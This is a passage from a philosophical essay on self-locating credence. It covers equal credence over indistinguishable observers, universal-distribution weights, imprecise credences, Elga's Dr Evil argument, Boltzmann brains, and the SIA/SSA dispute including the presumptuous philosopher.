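However, they would learn differently. Suppose the woman opens her door, finds a 7 and leaves. Later she wakes in a second building of the same design, where ten people all remember finding that 7. Assume that the ideal's weights are the same in both buildings and that, given those weights, knowing her first room gives her no further information about her current one.

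If she was certain of equal weights, her credence in room 7 remains one tenth. If she was certain that a single room had all the weight, she learned which room it was from the first door, so she is now certain of room 7.

Most people would be somewhere in between. Given the weights, the probability of finding a 7 both times is q_7 squared, so after one 7 her credence in another is

E[q_7²] / E[q_7] = 1/n + n × Var(q_7),

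where Var(q_7) is the variance of q_7, a measure of how uncertain she is about that weight. A single observation therefore raises her credence by n times the variance. If she had no uncertainty about the weight, she would learn nothing.

| Her opinion about the ideal's weights | Credence in room 7 at first | After one 7 | Expected value of learning the weights, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain that all ten are equal | 10% | 10% | 0 |
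| Every possible list of ten weights is equally likely | 10% | 18% | 0.54 |
| Certain of the model's weights, but not of their order | 10% | 26% | 0.82 |
| Certain that one unknown room has all the weight | 10% | 100% | 3.32 |

The last row is a limiting case because no room ever has zero weight, though the machine with the special comma came very close.

Keeping the weights fixed is also a simplification. A program that locates someone who has been in room 7 twice can use the same number both times, so the universal distribution would itself favour a repetition. The woman would then have reason to expect another 7 both from what she has learned about the weights and because the ideal prior favours repeated patterns.

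Which row describes her makes no difference to a single bet with the door shut, but it matters if she expects to be in this position again or if someone offers to sell her information about the ideal. The number 1/n only summarizes her opinions, so she also needs to keep track of how uncertain she is about each weight.

### Is this a small version of the ideal, or only a guess?

People often use a rough version of an ideal method. After a negative medical test, for example, a patient may multiply a rough guess at the odds that she was ill by a rough figure for the test's reliability. A full Bayesian calculation would use more evidence and better numbers, but the rough one is useful because it has the same structure and works for the same reason. A quick estimate of whether to go back for a forgotten umbrella similarly approximates a complete expected-value calculation.

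Equal credence seems to have no such relation to the universal distribution. The woman hasn't run a few short programs and skipped the long ones, or roughly measured some locating programs. On this objection, she is guessing what answer an unknown method would give, and describing her as following it approximately is misleading.

The derivation gives a partial answer. Given her opinions about the ideal prior, one tenth is the exact expected value of the weight it gives each candidate, and taking expected values is a normal part of Bayesian reasoning. She is like someone betting on a race before the form guide is published. She knows the guide will favour some horses but has no idea which, and it would be odd to say that she can't have sensible odds until she has read it.

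But the universal distribution contributes little to this answer. Suppose we replaced it with an ideal that gives more weight to tall occupants, or to those with rare blood groups. If her ignorance about the new weights were symmetric, the same proof would again give one tenth, because it uses no facts about programs, machines or simplicity. So the reasons for favoring the universal distribution, such as its ability to learn any computable pattern, don't support her credence of one tenth.

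The objection is therefore right about where her credence comes from. It doesn't show that she should have a different one, since by her own estimate every alternative has a higher expected penalty. But it does undermine any claim that the good results of equal credence support the universal distribution. Anyone who defends the distribution because it agrees with common sense about ten similar rooms is relying on their own ignorance of its weights.

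The objection is stronger when relabelling cannot settle the matter. If a coin toss decides whether the building has ten occupants or ninety, swapping the names of two rooms doesn't help her compare heads with tails. She would have to guess how the ideal compares the two worlds, without a symmetry to guide her. Infinite lists are also a problem, because equal credences over an infinite list cannot add up to 1.

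### A range instead of a number

Another view is that someone this ignorant should not have a precise credence. On the theory of *imprecise credences*, a person's state of belief is a set of probability assignments, and she regards one outcome as at least as likely as another only if every assignment in the set makes it so. If some assignments make the first outcome more likely and others make the second more likely, she does not rank the two, which is different from regarding them as equally likely.

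Suppose the woman's set contains every way of assigning the model's ten weights to the ten rooms. Her credence in each room is then the range from 1/60 to 0.45. She doesn't regard room 7 as more likely than room 2, less likely, or equally likely.

This shows that symmetry alone does not force the answer 1/n. Relabelling the rooms leaves the set unchanged, so her ignorance is fully symmetric, but she still has no single credence. The derivation also assumed that she has definite probabilities for the different lists of weights. Defenders of imprecise credences can reject that assumption by arguing that if she has no grounds for choosing a credence about her room, she has no better grounds for choosing credences about the ideal's weights.

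The two views lead to different choices. Suppose a ticket costs $1 and pays a prize if she is in room 7. With equal credence, she should buy it if the prize is above $10. With the range, buying is better on every member of the set only if the prize is above $60, and refusing is better on every member only if the prize is below about $2.22. Between those amounts, the usual rule for imprecise credences allows either choice. Raising the prize from $20 to $25 raises the ticket's expected value on every member, but doesn't settle whether she should buy it.

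This can be expensive. Suppose she is offered ten such tickets, one for each room, each costing $1 and paying $20. She may refuse each ticket considered separately, but if she refuses all ten, she passes up a certain profit of $10, because exactly one ticket must win. A defender can reply that she should compare whole plans. According to every member of the set, buying all ten is better than refusing all ten, so the theory tells her not to refuse them all. This reply works if she knows about all the offers in advance, but not if they come one at a time without warning.

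Her set also makes it hard to learn from evidence. Each member is based on a single fixed list of weights, so finding a 7 in the first building doesn't change any member's probability for a 7 in the second, and the range is still 1/60 to 0.45. Yet the lists that gave room 7 a weight of 0.45 made the observation 27 times as probable as those that gave it 1/60. Some versions of the theory address this by giving each member a weight and adjusting it according to how probable that member made the evidence. If she starts with equal weights on all the orders, adjusts them this way and then averages, she gets the 26% from the table. But she is then using the precise probabilities over lists that she wanted to avoid.

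Someone certain that the weights are equal and someone who knows nothing about them would both report one tenth, but a precise reasoner can express the difference through her uncertainty about the weights, as the table shows. The wish to express this difference is part of the range's appeal, but it isn't enough to justify a range.

The argument for a range is better when she has conflicting reasons and no way to weigh them. In the building with primes, hats and pigeons, she might think that the primes favour the left-hand rooms and the hats favour the right-hand ones, but be unable to say which consideration is stronger, which is different from the symmetry between the sides of a fair coin.

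She can tell the two apart by imagining a small piece of evidence in favour of one room. Suppose she learns that one of the many locating methods needs one symbol fewer for room 7 than she had thought, and nothing else changes. If her ignorance was symmetric, she should now consider room 7 slightly more likely than the others. If she still can't compare room 7 with room 2, she was never treating them as equally likely, and a range describes her credence better.

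If she can tell ten rooms apart only by labels that mean nothing to her, the slightest evidence seems enough to favour one room over the others, and one tenth is a reasonable credence for each. The case for a single number is weaker when she has many conflicting clues about what the ideal would favour. But if she uses a range instead, its endpoints also need to be justified. The endpoints 1/60 and 0.45 came from the toy model. If she knew only that every room has some weight, her range for each room would run from just above 0 to just below 1.

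## What to count as a candidate, and whether equal credence is justified

The woman arrived at one tenth because she did not know which rooms the ideal prior favours. Some philosophers defend equal credence as a principle of rationality, which would apply to her whatever she knew or suspected about an ideal prior. Either way, she needs a list of candidates before she can divide her credence equally among them, and there is more than one way to draw up that list.

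Suppose the occupant of room 7 is a simulated person whose experiences match those of the other nine occupants. The computer is two atoms thick, and either layer could run the simulation alone. This occupant also wakes in the same state on two mornings, while the others wake only once.

| What she counts | Total | Number in room 7 | Credence in room 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observers | 10 | 1 | 10% |
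| Awakenings | 11 | 2 | 18% |
| Awakenings of each physical copy | 13 | 4 | 31% |

A candidate is a person at a time, which rules out the first row. But that definition doesn't settle whether a two-layer computer holds one person or two, or how long a "time" lasts. *Probabilistic inference in very large universes* (Azhar, Guth and Namjoo, 2026) uses *observer-instants*, each an observer at one exact time. Every awakening contains infinitely many instants, so the woman would have to compare lengths of time instead of counting. An occupant who stayed in this state for an hour would then get six times the credence of one who noticed a difference after ten minutes.

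Azhar and colleagues count an observer-instant as a candidate only if it shares the reasoner's *subjective state*, meaning everything she believes at that moment about herself and her surroundings, true or false. Including more candidates would require an arbitrary boundary (they mention having to decide whether Neanderthals are enough like us) and would ignore information she has.

The choice of which candidates to list can greatly affect the credences. In an example from the physicists Garriga and Vilenkin, half of all civilisations are large and half are small, each has exactly one astronomer, and nobody knows the size of her own civilisation. An astronomer should think it equally likely that hers is large or small. If large civilisations have a million members and small ones a thousand, an ordinary citizen should be about 99.9% confident that hers is large. Both are right, because they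 have different evidence.

The woman can use this rule to decide who belongs on the list, but not to decide how many observers a two-layer computer contains. Azhar and colleagues count any physical thing that can record and use information as an observer. Each layer can do that, and so can the whole computer.

### A computer that splits in two

Christiano used the two-layer computer to argue that every answer has an awkward consequence. If the layers are separated, two computers, each one atom thick, still run the same simulation. Either the two thin computers together have the same weight as the original, or separating the layers changes the total weight.

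If the layers had less weight while joined, then separating them creates weight, and it matters morally whether someone does so, even though nobody's experience changes. It is also unclear when the weight increases, since the layers may have been working independently while they still touched. Nor is it clear whether two distant computers would count as one copy or two if they compared their states every second and were set to destroy themselves if they ever differed.

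Christiano therefore accepted that the same experience counts for more on some hardware than on other hardware. He argued that UDASSA implies this, because for any program that locates the simulation on a thin computer, there are two equally long programs that locate it on the thick one, one for each layer. Separating the layers doesn't change the number of programs.

Dai replied with a thought experiment in which a simulated person learns that she is running on a two-atom computer. Its keeper offers either to move her to a one-atom computer or to toss a coin and shut her down if it lands tails. The move would halve her weight for certain, and the toss would halve its expected value. If weight measures how much of her experience there is, she should be indifferent between a move she would never notice and an even chance of ceasing to exist. Dai reasonably found this counterintuitive.

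The calculation also assumes that a locating program states a position. A program could instead find the computer at an early date and then follow it through time. Following a computer while it loses a layer takes hardly any extra instructions, so the person's weight would barely change. Following it after it splits takes about one more bit, to say which half to follow, so each half would get half the weight. On this version, thickness doesn't matter and splitting leaves the total weight unchanged. Nobody knows which kind of program is shorter for a real observer.

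Dai raised another counting problem. Suppose someone makes a copy of you, and later makes a copy of that copy. Your probability of ending up as the original is 1/2 if you follow the copyings one at a time, but 1/3 if you count the people at the end. Dai pointed out that UDASSA gives weights to observer-moments but has no rule for turning those weights into expectations about what will happen to you next.

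The woman can treat some of this as further uncertainty about the ideal. One kind of locating program might specify a room and then a morning, so that the two awakenings in room 7 share one tenth. Another might number all eleven awakenings, which gives room 7 two elevenths. If she is equally confident in each kind, and otherwise symmetrically ignorant, her credence in room 7 is about 14%. She can still use the default, but she now has to judge how plausible each kind of program is, and she can't do that by symmetry.

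### No process puts anyone in a room

Ordinary probability has a similar difficulty, known as *Bertrand's paradox*, in which equal credence gives different answers depending on how one divides up the possibilities. Someone who describes a die as landing "1" or "not 1" should not give each outcome a credence of one half. In a less obvious case, a needle falls on a floor whose cracks are exactly one needle's length apart. Spreading our credence evenly over the needle's possible angles gives about a 64% chance that it crosses a crack, while spreading it evenly over how far the needle reaches across the boards gives 50%.

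Adlam (2024) argues in *Against Self-Location* that the right division depends on how the needle falls. Someone who drops it without aiming treats all angles alike, so the first answer is correct, and repeated trials confirm it. Someone who aims at the cracks needs different probabilities. Equal credence works as a first guess about the symmetries of a physical process, and we can check the guess.

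The ten-room building has no such process to guess about. Adlam distinguishes *superficial* self-location, where the candidates belong to different possible worlds, from *pure* self-location, where they all belong to the same one. Someone who wakes without a clock and wonders what time it is has the superficial kind, because her body determined when she woke and the world would have been different if she had woken an hour later. The uncertainty of the woman in the building is pure, because ten people woke in ten rooms and no further event assigned her to one of them.

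Nothing physical favours one share per person over some other division. Adlam imagines five copies of a person kept unconscious for a year and fed in the ratio 1:1:2:4:10. If their masses end up in the same ratio, the heaviest copy gets a credence of 20% under one share per person and 56% under one share per kilogram. Division by persons seems more natural, but our sense of what is natural comes from dice and clocks, where a physical process selects the outcome.

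The philosopher David Builes has defended equal credence against this kind of objection. His principle itself specifies how to divide credence, giving each centred world an equal share. Adlam compares this to a rule that always assigns probability one sixth to each face of a die, which is definite but wrong for loaded dice. Builes also points out that if you favour one position, your duplicate, who has the same evidence, will favour it too, so the two of you will disagree about who is where. Adlam replies that this disagreement is a fault only if there is a single correct credence, and whether there is one is the point in dispute.

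Builes's better argument is that no reason could favour one candidate over another, since the hypothesis that you are one person is no simpler or more explanatory than the hypothesis that you are her duplicate. But this argument would support every other division equally well, including the one by mass. Some reasons do bear on how a fair die lands, and they balance for the six faces but not for "1" and "not 1". If no reason could bear on which person you are, the reasons balance trivially under every division.

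This is a serious objection to the principle, but someone who accepts the universal distribution can answer it. She thinks reasons of the kind Adlam excludes do exist, namely the lengths of locating programs. These lengths are mathematical facts, so she can be uncertain about them in the ordinary way and ask which division leaves her opinions about them symmetric. Like the default, this answer works only if she accepts a short locating program as a reason to believe she is the person it locates.

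### Elga's argument for equal credence

The best-known attempt to derive the principle is Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*. Dr Evil, safe in a battlestation on the moon, is about to destroy the Earth when he receives a message. Its senders, who never lie, have created a duplicate of him in a replica of the battlestation, and the duplicate is reading the same message. If the duplicate doesn't surrender within ten minutes, they will torture him. Elga argues that Dr Evil should be as confident that he is the duplicate as that he is Dr Evil, so he has good reason to surrender.

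Elga's principle covers candidates in the same possible world whose experiences are indistinguishable. He calls it absurd to extend it to different worlds, because you would then have to think you are as likely to be a brain in a vat as to be living your ordinary life.

Gallow, in *Indifference to Anti-Humean Chances*, shows a related problem with spreading credence equally over all possibilities. Suppose a coin has a 90% chance of heads in two possibilities, landing heads in the first and tails in the second. Equal credence makes the two equally likely, but anyone who defers to the chances must favour the first by nine to one. Gallow separates two claims that are often treated as one: that propositions deserve equal credence if the evidence bears on them in the same way, and that, before any evidence comes in, it bears on all complete descriptions of the world in the same way. Only someone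 who accepts both faces the conflict. The woman's default is similarly conditional, since she treats the rooms equally only while her opinions about the ideal are symmetric, whereas Elga's principle has no such condition.

His argument concerns a man called Al. Researchers duplicate him in his sleep, and in the morning Al and the duplicate wake in indistinguishable states. The researchers also toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads, which has no effect on the duplication. Elga makes three claims about what Al should believe when he wakes:

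1. His credence in heads should be 10%.
2. If he learned that he was Al, his credence in heads should still be 10%.
3. If he learned that either he was Al and the coin landed heads, or he was the duplicate and it landed tails, his credence in heads should still be 10%.

Let a be Al's credence that he is Al. By claims 1 and 2, the toss is independent of who he is, so he gives 0.1a to being Al with heads and 0.9(1 − a) to being the duplicate with tails. Claim 3 then requires

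0.1a / (0.1a + 0.9(1 − a)) = 0.1,

which is true only if a = 1/2.

The argument depends mainly on claim 3, which Elga supports with another case. The researchers let only Al wake if the coin landed heads, and only the duplicate if it landed tails, keeping the other in a coma. Whoever wakes is in the position that claim 3 describes. Before he fell asleep, Al knew that the chance of heads was 10%. Elga holds that Al has neither gained nor lost information relevant to the toss when he wakes, so his credence in heads should stay at 10%.

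Al's memory of being Al gives him no reason to infer that the coin landed heads, because the duplicate would have the same memories. Elga compares Al to a man locked in the boot of a car who knows that he will wake at one o'clock and again at two, with no memory of the first awakening. When this man wakes, remembering no earlier awakening gives him no reason to think it is one o'clock.

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, object that the coma argument is circular. On waking, Al has lost the information that he is Al and learned that his identity depends on the toss. Whether this should change his credence in heads depends on a, the credence he already gives to being Al. His credence in heads stays at 10%, as Elga requires, if a is 0.5, but rises to 50% if a is 0.9 and to about 92% if a is 0.99. Al can therefore accept claim 3 only if he has already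 divided his credence equally between being Al and being the duplicate, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

The charge of circularity seems right about the argument as Elga presented it. He replied by email that one could accept claim 3 as a premise without defending it, if it is plausible on its own. Azhar and colleagues agree that this would remove the circularity but don't find the claim plausible on its own.

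The case for equal credence still has some force. The numbered-rooms model gives room 1 nine times the weight of room 7, so if Al slept in room 1 and the duplicate in room 7, a would be 0.9. Al would then go to bed with 10% credence in heads, knowing that whoever woke would rationally have 50%. It is odd, though not contradictory, for a predictable awakening to change anyone's opinion of the coin so much.

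In *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, Weatherson (2005) objects that indifference principles usually confuse risk with uncertainty. A coin with a known chance of heads is a risk, and a definite credence fits it. On this view, no definite credence fits the question of who Al is, and the coma case ties the toss to that question. If Al's credence that he is Al were a range from 10% to 90%, his credence in heads would range from about 1% to 50%. This objection bears on the default, as does the earlier case for imprecise credences.

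The charge of circularity does not affect the default of equal credence, because the derivation from ignorance does not involve coins or comas. Azhar and colleagues themselves accept that equal credence is reasonable when Al has no reason to favour either identity, and they agree that Dr Evil should surrender if he fears torture more than he enjoys his plans.

### Counting the people who predict correctly

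In their 2026 paper, Azhar and colleagues defend equal credence by its results. An observer should make predictions as if someone had picked her at random from all the observer-instants that share her subjective state. They argue that if the theory generating the predictions is correct, this rule maximizes the expected fraction of observers who predict correctly. (It also gives more weight to universes that contain more of these observer-instants.)

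Suppose every occupant of the ten-room building has to guess whether her room number is above 3. With equal credence, they all guess that it is, and seven of them are right. The numbered-rooms model gives rooms 1 to 3 a combined credence of 75%, so they all guess that their number is 3 or lower, and only three are right.

As with the average penalties earlier, this counts against the model only for someone who thinks that each occupant's success matters equally. Adlam points out more generally that we can't say a way of forming beliefs tends to produce true ones until we say for whom, and that the answer already fixes the credences. The guessing example is also a weak test of the exact credence, since a credence of 51% in a number above 3 would produce the same seven correct guesses as one of 70%.

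Azhar and colleagues also argue from how cosmological theories are tested. In a large enough universe, a theory may predict that nearly all observers with our evidence will see one result and a few will see another. If we see the rarer result, a defender of the theory could always say that we are among the few. Azhar and colleagues conclude that it would be essentially impossible to rule out any theory by observation without assuming we are typical.

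This is a good reason to fix the weights before looking at the result, but a weaker reason to make them equal. The numbered-rooms model also gives definite predictions, and if the woman opens her door and finds a 10, that counts against it. The argument only rules out choosing the weights afterwards to save a theory. That is a serious concern for anyone who uses program length, because the choice of machine leaves so much freedom in setting the weights.

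### Boltzmann brains

A *Boltzmann brain* is a brain that forms through a random fluctuation of matter, has experiences for a moment and then disappears. Such fluctuations are extremely rare, but some cosmological theories predict a universe that lasts so long that these brains vastly outnumber ordinary observers. Some of them would briefly have exactly the experiences you are having now.

Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues explain in *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability* why this is a problem for equal credence. Suppose that ordinary scientific methods strongly support a theory on which most observers with your evidence are Boltzmann brains. If you accept the theory and give equal credence to being each of these observers, you should think that you are probably a Boltzmann brain. But a Boltzmann brain's memories of telescopes and textbooks are products of chance, so you have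 lost your reason to believe the theory. You can either reject the theory despite the evidence for it or conclude that you are hallucinating on a massive scale, and both are forms of scepticism. Azhar and colleagues reject theories on which Boltzmann brains predominate.

A similar problem arises with technology. If engineers were close to being able to put people's brains in vats and feed them false experiences, someone who used equal credence and trusted her own senses would have to be confident that the project would fail or that humanity would end first, and it seems strange that she could know this.

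Dogramaci and colleagues examine the alternative of giving less credence to positions in which you are deceived. This has some independent support, because many replies to scepticism justify trusting only yourself. Inquiry may require you to assume that your own senses are reliable, but not that everyone else's are.

### Giving less weight to deceived observers

Favouring undeceived observers causes problems for credences about coin tosses. In the main example of Dogramaci and colleagues, one person lives in a green room on Monday and dies that night. If a fair coin then lands tails, a new person lives in a green room on Tuesday. If it lands heads, the new person lives in a white room lit by green light, and so is deceived about its colour. Nobody else ever exists, and everyone sees green whichever way the coin lands.

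Suppose a deceived position gets one tenth of the weight of an undeceived one. On Monday the coin hasn't landed yet, so heads and tails should be equally likely, and the two Monday positions each get weight x. The Tuesday position after tails is also undeceived and gets x. The Tuesday position after heads gets x/10. The four weights add up to 3.1x, and the two heads positions have 1.1x of that. So before getting any evidence, one's credence that a fair coin lands heads would be only about 35%.

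Dogramaci and colleagues consider two ways to make each outcome of the coin toss have a probability of 1/2 again. The first leaves part of each 1/2 for the possibility that one doesn't exist. The second divides the whole 1/2 among the people who exist after that outcome.

| | Leaving room for nonexistence | Dividing everything among the people |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Monday | 10/40 | 20/44 |
| Heads, Tuesday (deceived) | 1/40 | 2/44 |
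| Tails, Monday | 10/40 | 11/44 |
| Tails, Tuesday | 10/40 | 11/44 |
| One doesn't exist (all with heads) | 9/40 | 0 |
| Credence in heads on seeing green | 11/31, about 35% | 1/2 |
| Credence in heads on learning it is Monday | 1/2 | 20/31, about 65% |

Leaving room for nonexistence gives the right answer on Monday, but a person who knows only that she sees green is still only 35% confident in heads. Dividing all the credence among the people keeps her at 50% until she learns that it is Monday. She must then be 65% confident that a fair coin, not yet tossed, will land heads, which is hard to accept. Equal credence avoids the conflict in this case because there are two people whichever way the coin lands, and each position gets a quarter. It has its own problems with coins when the outcomes contain different numbers of people.

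In another case, which involves no coin, you have your eyes closed and know that you will see a red wall when you open them. You are 10% confident that the wall is white and trick lighting makes it look red. If you allow for nonexistence and use the same discount of one tenth, your credence in trick lighting falls to about 1% when you open your eyes, even though you knew exactly what you would see. You could therefore become more confident that the lighting is normal just by deciding to look.

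Discounting people who will be deceived later, as well as those deceived now, keeps your credences from changing when you open your eyes. But Dogramaci and colleagues show that this conflicts with deference to chance when a future toss determines whether the deception happens.

It is also unclear who counts as deceived. A person who presses a button marked "red light" and sees a white wall look red isn't deceived in any worrying sense, but her visual experience is inaccurate. The natural definition, that someone is deceived if the beliefs that are rational on her evidence are false, would be circular, because the discount is part of an account of which beliefs are rational.

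### How program length treats a Boltzmann brain

The ideal prior gives candidates unequal weights without needing a definition of deception. Müller discusses Boltzmann brains alongside duplicates and simulated agents. His theory derives the chance of an observer's next experience from her present state alone, so the number of brains that share that state doesn't matter. For a Boltzmann brain, the next experience would be noise. Programs that account for an orderly past already produce an orderly continuation, whereas a program that breaks off needs extra symbols to specify when. An orderly continuation is therefore much more probable than noise.

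A similar calculation applies to who you are. Suppose a universe contains 2^2000 Boltzmann brains, of which 2^1000 have exactly your data, and one ordinary observer who also has it. Equal credence makes it 2^1000 times as likely that you are a Boltzmann brain. Now suppose a two-symbol machine can locate the ordinary observer with 300 bits, but can locate each Boltzmann brain only by its place in a list, which takes 2000 bits. Ignoring the code that these programs share, the matching brains have a combined weight of 2^1000 × 2^(-2000) = 2^(-1000). The ordinary observer has a weight of 2^(-300), so you are 2^700 times as likely to be her.

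If the universe lasts longer and contains 2^3000 Boltzmann brains, of which 2^2000 match your data, each index takes 3000 bits and the matching brains' combined weight is still 2^(-1000). Having more brains doesn't increase this weight, because it depends on the proportion that match.

The figures are invented, and the real ones are unknown and depend on the choice of machine. Still, a person who finds this reasoning plausible is no longer symmetrically ignorant about Boltzmann brains and ordinary observers, so the default doesn't require her to treat them equally. She can consistently give equal credence to being in each of ten similar rooms and almost none to being a Boltzmann brain. The sceptical argument is a problem for the principle, which requires equal credence whatever she thinks about locating programs.

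However, weighting by program length also conflicts with chance, as does any weighting that varies with the result of a toss. If tails puts Tuesday's person in room 1 and heads puts her in room 7, the numbered-rooms model gives the two positions weights that differ by a factor of nine, almost the same as the discount for deception. This is a bigger problem for the ideal than for the default, but it does give the woman a reason to hesitate before deferring to the ideal.

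### Betting at 75 to 25

In a building with only rooms 1 and 2, the numbered-rooms model gives room 1 a credence of 75% and room 2 a credence of 25%. Suppose both occupants wake in the same state, and someone offers each of them a bet that wins $30 in room 1 and loses $70 in room 2. To one person waking with these credences, the bet is worth

0.75 × $30 − 0.25 × $70 = $5,

so she accepts. The other occupant reasons in the same way and accepts too. One of them wins $30, the other loses $70, and the pair has lost $40. With equal credence, each would have valued the bet at −$20 and refused.

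Adlam quotes a common kind of argument from Bostrom, who supports a certain credence for prisoners in a dungeon by pointing out that 90% of them would win if they all bet on it. But Adlam asks why a person who wants to win money for herself should care how the whole group does. Such a person can't tell herself apart from the others, but that doesn't limit her to a policy that benefits the group, because she can still care about some members more than others.

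The $40 loss therefore doesn't show that 75% is the wrong credence. An occupant who wants the pair to do well should refuse the bet even if she is 75% confident that she is in room 1, because the pair will lose $40 whichever room she is in. If she cares three times as much about the person in room 1, she values the result at 3 × $30 − $70 = $20 and should accept, without needing an opinion about which person she is. Someone who watched the two occupants bet could not tell whether they had unequal credences or unequal concerns.

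Adlam concludes that, as far as practical decisions go, such credences only encode goals. Let c_i be how much the agent values a dollar won by candidate i. The bets that best serve her goal are those she would make if she maximized her expected winnings with credences

p_i = c_i / (the sum of all the c's).

Once she has chosen the c's, she has nothing left to find out. A gambler at a roulette table, by contrast, must study the wheel to learn how often the ball lands on red, because wanting to win as much as possible doesn't tell her that.

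On this view, a person may reasonably decide that she doesn't care what Boltzmann brains win, because nearly all of them disappear before they could spend their winnings. She will then bet as if she were certain that she isn't one. Adlam suggests that authors who conclude we are probably living in a simulation should say instead that we should give this a high credence if we care equally about all our duplicates.

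Dai considered a similar reading of UDASSA in his exchange with Christiano. He asked whether the universal distribution measures how much each observer-moment exists or how much one cares about it, and said he was still going back and forth. The second reading makes his example of the two-atom computer easier to accept. If the weights are degrees of care, the simulated person is free to prefer thinner hardware to a coin toss that may end her life. Dai added that if human values are complicated, there is no reason for degrees of care to follow the simplest rule, so they might depart from the universal distribution.

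This reading would undermine the default more than any difficulty with coins or Boltzmann brains. If the weights are degrees of care, the lists of weights that the woman averages over describe her own priorities. She may well be unsure of them, but she would hardly expect to discover them by searching for short programs. If she cares equally about the ten occupants, she can, without estimating anything, bet as if each room had a probability of one tenth. If she cares more about the person in room 1, her ignorance of locating programs gives her no reason to stop favoring that person.

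## Comparing worlds that contain different numbers of candidates

Suppose the builder tossed a fair coin before anyone woke. If it landed heads, he filled ten rooms, numbered 1 to 10. If it landed tails, he filled ninety, numbered 1 to 90. All the occupants know this, and they all wake in the same state. The woman now has a hundred candidates, ten in one possible world and ninety in the other, and has to decide how confident to be that the coin landed heads.

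She can swap any two of the ten heads rooms, or any two of the ninety tails rooms, without changing her opinions about the ideal prior's weights. So if her credence in heads is h, symmetric ignorance gives each heads room h/10 and each tails room (1 − h)/90. It doesn't constrain h, because no relabelling turns ten rooms into ninety.

She might look for a larger symmetry. If her opinions stayed the same when she swapped a heads room with a tails room, all hundred candidates would have the same expected weight and h would be 10%. If they stayed the same when she swapped the total weights of the two worlds, h would be 50%. She can't have both symmetries, and to choose between them she would have to know whether a program needs more symbols to locate someone in a crowded world. She can't infer that from her ignorance about individual rooms.

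### Three answers to one toss

The standard rules and the numbered-rooms model each give the two worlds definite weights. The coin is fair, and we can assume that the codes for the two buildings are equally long, so any difference between the weights comes from the candidates.

| Rule | Weight of heads | Weight of tails | Credence in heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| SSA | 1 | 1 | 50% |
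| Numbered-rooms model | 0.741 | 0.925 | 44% |

In the model, the eighty extra rooms add little weight because their numbers have four to seven binary digits. The total weight of the rooms filled after tails would stay below 1 however many the builder filled, so her credence in heads would never fall below about 43%.

The figure for SSA assumes that the occupants are the only observers in her reference class. In *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence*, Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell (2022) state SSA as a rule for multiplying each world's prior probability by the proportion of its observers who are candidates. If her reference class also includes a thousand people outside the building, whichever way the coin lands, these proportions are 10/1010 for heads and 90/1090 for tails, and SSA gives heads a probability of about 11%. With billions of people outside, SSA gives practically the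 same answer as SIA. The two rules disagree sharply only when the toss changes a large part of the reference class, so from here on the building contains everyone who exists.

Isaacs and colleagues also discuss a rule under which a world keeps its full prior probability as long as it contains at least one candidate. This gives heads 50% no matter who lives outside, but it fails in a simpler case. Suppose there are three people, and a coin toss determines whether one of them sees a red light (heads) or two do (tails). Seeing red seems to favour tails by two to one, but under this rule it favours neither, because somebody sees red either way.

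### What the locating program would have to do

The woman could choose between these answers if she knew how the shortest locating programs work.

Suppose we locate each candidate by a position in space, and every position takes k symbols to specify in both worlds. This could happen if the building has ninety rooms either way and heads leaves eighty of them empty. Each of the hundred candidates then has weight 3^(-k), so tails has nine times the weight of heads, which is the same result as SIA.

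A program could instead choose an occupant at random. The input tape is random, so the program can make the choice by reading more symbols. To choose fairly among ten people, it reads three symbols, which have 27 possible values. It assigns two values to each person and reads three more symbols if one of the seven spare values comes up. It is practically certain to choose someone eventually, so all the programs that begin with this instruction have the same combined weight whether there are ten people or ninety. That gives heads 50%, as SSA does. If the program draws from a wider class, some draws select people with different data, and these don't count towards the weight of D, so the result depends on the reference class, as it does under SSA.

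Random sampling isn't the only way to get this result. Pointing to one of N people takes log2 N bits if everyone's index has the same length, and on a two-symbol machine this gives each person weight 1/N. The cost is about 3.3 bits for ten people and 6.5 for ninety. Each tails candidate therefore has a ninth of the weight of a heads candidate, but there are nine times as many of them, so the totals are equal. (An actual index has a whole number of bits. With 4 bits for ten people and 7 for ninety, the totals are 10/16 and 90/128, and heads gets 47%.)

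Finney, following a proposal of Dai's, expressed this penalty in physical terms. A universe's contribution to the weight of an observer-moment is the universe's own weight multiplied by the fraction of its resources that the observer-moment uses. This corresponds to program length because picking out a fraction f of a world takes about log2(1/f) bits, which multiplies the weight by f.

This rule can give either answer to the toss. If the building has ninety rooms whichever way the coin lands, each occupant uses 1/90 of it, so the totals are 10/90 for heads and 1 for tails, and heads gets 10%. If the builder puts up only ten rooms after heads, each occupant uses a tenth of the building, so both totals are 1 and heads gets 50%. The rule favors densely populated worlds, regardless of how many people they contain. A comment on the blog post *The Presumptuous Philosopher, self-locating information,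 and Solomonoff induction* explains why size alone doesn't help. If observers are spread evenly through space, three more bits of position cover eight times the volume and so eight times as many observers.

Finney predicted from this approach that the universe should not be much bigger than it needs to be for humans to exist, and that its entire future should not contain vastly more people than are alive today.

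Another post, *Solomonoff Induction and Sleeping Beauty*, defends SIA's answer on the ground that one observer can have several short descriptions. It uses a version of the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, presents as arguably a reason to accept SIA. A sleeper wakes only on Monday if a coin lands tails. If it lands heads, she wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and on Tuesday she doesn't remember the earlier awakening. "Tails" is enough to identify one awakening, and "Tuesday" is enough to identify another. Identifying the Monday after heads takes two facts, and therefore an extra bit, but the facts can come in either order. This gives two programs of half the weight, which together weigh as much as the program for either of the other awakenings, so each awakening gets 1/3.

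This count leaves out the programs "Heads, then Tuesday" and "Monday, then tails", which are valid descriptions but longer than necessary. If we include them, the tails awakening, the Tuesday awakening and the Monday awakening after heads have weights in the ratio 3:3:2. Tails then gets 37.5%, between SIA's 1/3 and SSA's 1/2. The post's author admits having no proof that larger cases favour SIA.

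### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom's best-known objection to SIA concerns physicists who have narrowed the possible laws of nature to two theories, T1 and T2. The theories are equally simple and fit the data equally well, but on T2 the universe contains a trillion times as many observers. The physicists plan an experiment to decide between them, but a philosopher says it is unnecessary because, by SIA, T2 is already a trillion times as likely as T1. Even if the experiment favoured T1 by a million to one, the philosopher would still favour T2 by a million to one. It is hard to believe that anyone could be so confident in T2 without running the experiment.

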